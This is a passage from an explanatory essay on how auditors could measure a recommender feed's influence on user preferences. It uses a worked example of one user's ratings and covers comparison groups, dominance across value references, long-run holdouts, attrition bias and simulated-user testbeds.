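Surveying people can also change their answers. In research that Kanwal and Tran review, people's answers depended on whether a researcher asked them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Someone who has rated fifty clips might also start paying more attention to clips. The auditor could test for this by randomly leaving some people out of the first survey and checking whether their later answers differ from everyone else's.

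### Report the shift separately from satisfaction

Omar's final score of 34 shows that he likes his feed, but not how far the feed changed what he likes. An auditor can estimate that from the comparison group:

Induced shift = (final − initial rating with the new feed) − (final − initial rating with the old feed)

For clips, this is (4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2 points. For news, it is (1 − 3) − (2.5 − 3) = −1.5 points. If the company publishes these figures next to its satisfaction score, readers can see that satisfaction rose while users' values moved towards what the feed offered, though the figures don't show whether that shift was good.

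The auditor needs to assign users to the two feeds at random and have them rate the same items at both dates, without seeing predicted scores. If the items changed, better clips would raise the ratings even if nobody's tastes had changed.

As with the influence budget, an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Averaging the size of each person's change avoids this, but it also counts random error as change. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, people whose tastes stay the same will appear to change by about 1.1 points on average. The auditor could estimate this error by asking some people the same questions twice within a few days, but would still need the comparison group to separate natural shifts from those the recommender caused.

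People may also start using the rating scale differently. If the new feed makes Omar rate more generously, his ratings will rise without any change in what he would choose. Kurtzon notes that additional data might connect preferences across two periods. A researcher could ask Omar how many minutes of some unrelated activity he would give up to watch a clip. This works only if he values the activity equally at both dates, and a year with the app could have changed that too.

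### Look for feeds that are better by every reference

Some comparisons don't require anyone to choose between Omar's initial and final values. Suppose the app could also offer 6 news items, 2 clips and 2 documentaries. Omar values a documentary at 4 initially and 3 at the end of the year, when the comparison group values one at 3.5.

| Feed | By initial values | By the comparison group's values | By final values |
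|---|---|---|---|
| 8 news, 2 clips | 26 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 news, 8 clips | 14 | 21 | 34 |
| 6 news, 2 clips, 2 documentaries | 28 | 26 | 20 |

The feed with documentaries beats the old feed in every column, so the company can rule out the old one. It also wins under any weighted average of the three sets of values, so nobody has to agree on the weights. Changing the scale of a column makes no difference either, because each comparison stays within one column. But the feed with documentaries scores higher than the one with mostly clips in some columns and lower in others, so this method can't rank those two.

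This approach is less demanding than giving a veto to every version of Omar that some feed could produce. The auditor compares feeds the company might use, judges them by values people actually hold, and doesn't have to define what "doing nothing" means. However, a year of documentaries might give Omar a fourth set of values that nobody has surveyed. To account for this, the auditor would have to test every serious candidate feed on a group of people and include the values they end up with.

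Averages can mislead here too, because the feed with documentaries could be better in every column for the average user but worse for a large minority. With enough ratings from each person, the auditor could repeat the calculation for each user and report how many people the feed is better for by every reference. These individual results would be noisier than the averages, which may themselves be too imprecise to establish a small advantage in all three columns at once.

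### Hold back some new users

All of these measurements work better with a long-run randomized holdout, in which a company keeps a random group of people on a different ranking for months or years while everyone else gets the usual one. Companies already run field experiments, but to measure changing preferences they would also need to survey people repeatedly and include some new users.

New users matter because existing users' values may already reflect the feed's influence. In Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy example, if measurement began after Bob's conversion, his "initial" preferences would favour showing him conspiracy content forever. Likewise, an auditor who first surveyed Omar at the end of the year would record his "initial" values as 1 for news and 4 for clips. A holdout of only existing users also can't show a feed's full effect, since on X, switching the algorithm off did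 not reverse the effects of switching it on.

A company would randomly assign people to groups when they sign up and survey them before their first session. It would ask the same questions after a month, six months and a year. The study would end with a washout period in which every group gets identical feeds.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points. If only one new user in twenty answers all the surveys, the company must invite about 125,000 people per group. A large platform could do this easily, but few outside researchers could.

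People who leave are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 people get the new feed and 30 of them quit. The 70 who stay value clips at 4, and the 30 who quit would have said 1. The true average is 3.1, but a survey of the remaining users gives 4. A feed can therefore appear to create a taste for clips just by driving away people who dislike them. The company should keep surveying people who leave, and if they don't reply, it should report how much their answers could change the average. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average in this example could be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.3.

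A new user of one app has probably used others. If those apps have already given her a taste for clips, the holdout will measure only what this app adds. As in other experiments on individuals, the holdout group also still sees posts that creators made to do well in the main ranking, so the experiment may underestimate the recommender's effect on everyone together.

Over a year, the company will probably change the main ranking many times, so the result will describe the combined effect of several versions, some of which no longer exist. Freezing one version for another random group would give a clearer comparison, but that version would become outdated as the catalogue changed. The company could keep starting new holdouts, but each would still take a year to produce a one-year result.

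### What simulated users could validate

Researchers could test these measurements on simulated users whose preferences change. Because the researchers would know each user's true values, including those she would have had with another feed, they could check how closely an estimator recovered them from clicks and survey answers.

Martin did something similar with simulated shoppers in *Changing Tastes Versus Specification Error in Cost-of-Living Measurement* (2020). The shoppers could substitute some groups of goods for one another more easily than others, but the statistical model assumed all goods were equally easy to substitute. Several price indices then gave noticeably different results whether or not tastes had changed, so an analyst who took those differences as a sign of changing tastes could have reported a change that never happened. An index based on intermediate tastes performed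 fairly well. Martin recommends estimating several models and reporting the range of results.

A testbed for recommenders should therefore include simulated people whose tastes never change, though they might get bored, learn about new items, become stricter raters or quit. Any induced shift that an estimator reports for these people is a false alarm, so researchers can measure how often it makes this mistake. The testbed could also go beyond the single rule of preference change that Carroll and colleagues used and include users who deliberately steer the feed. It could also show how many people a holdout needs and how much worse the results get when a third of them leave.

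Since simulated users change only in the ways that researchers specify, an estimator that passed would also need testing against field experiments.

No such testbed could determine which preferences should count. Suppose two researchers run the same simulation of Omar. One labels his initial values "true welfare", and the other gives that label to his final values. Both versions contain the same clicks, survey answers and changes in taste, so no estimator can identify the right label from the data. If the researchers agree on one label in advance, they are back to a fixed-reward testbed.

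The choice between initial and final values would also affect when engineers should stop optimizing. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score has a single peak, and optimizing past it lowers the score. Suppose Omar's app replaces news with clips one slot at a time, and let n be the number of clips. The feed is worth 30 − 2n by his initial values and 10 + 3n by his final values. By his initial values, every added clip makes the feed worse, so the app should replace nothing, but by his final values it should fill all ten slots with clips. Engineers would still have to choose between the two sets of values even if they could estimate both perfectly.
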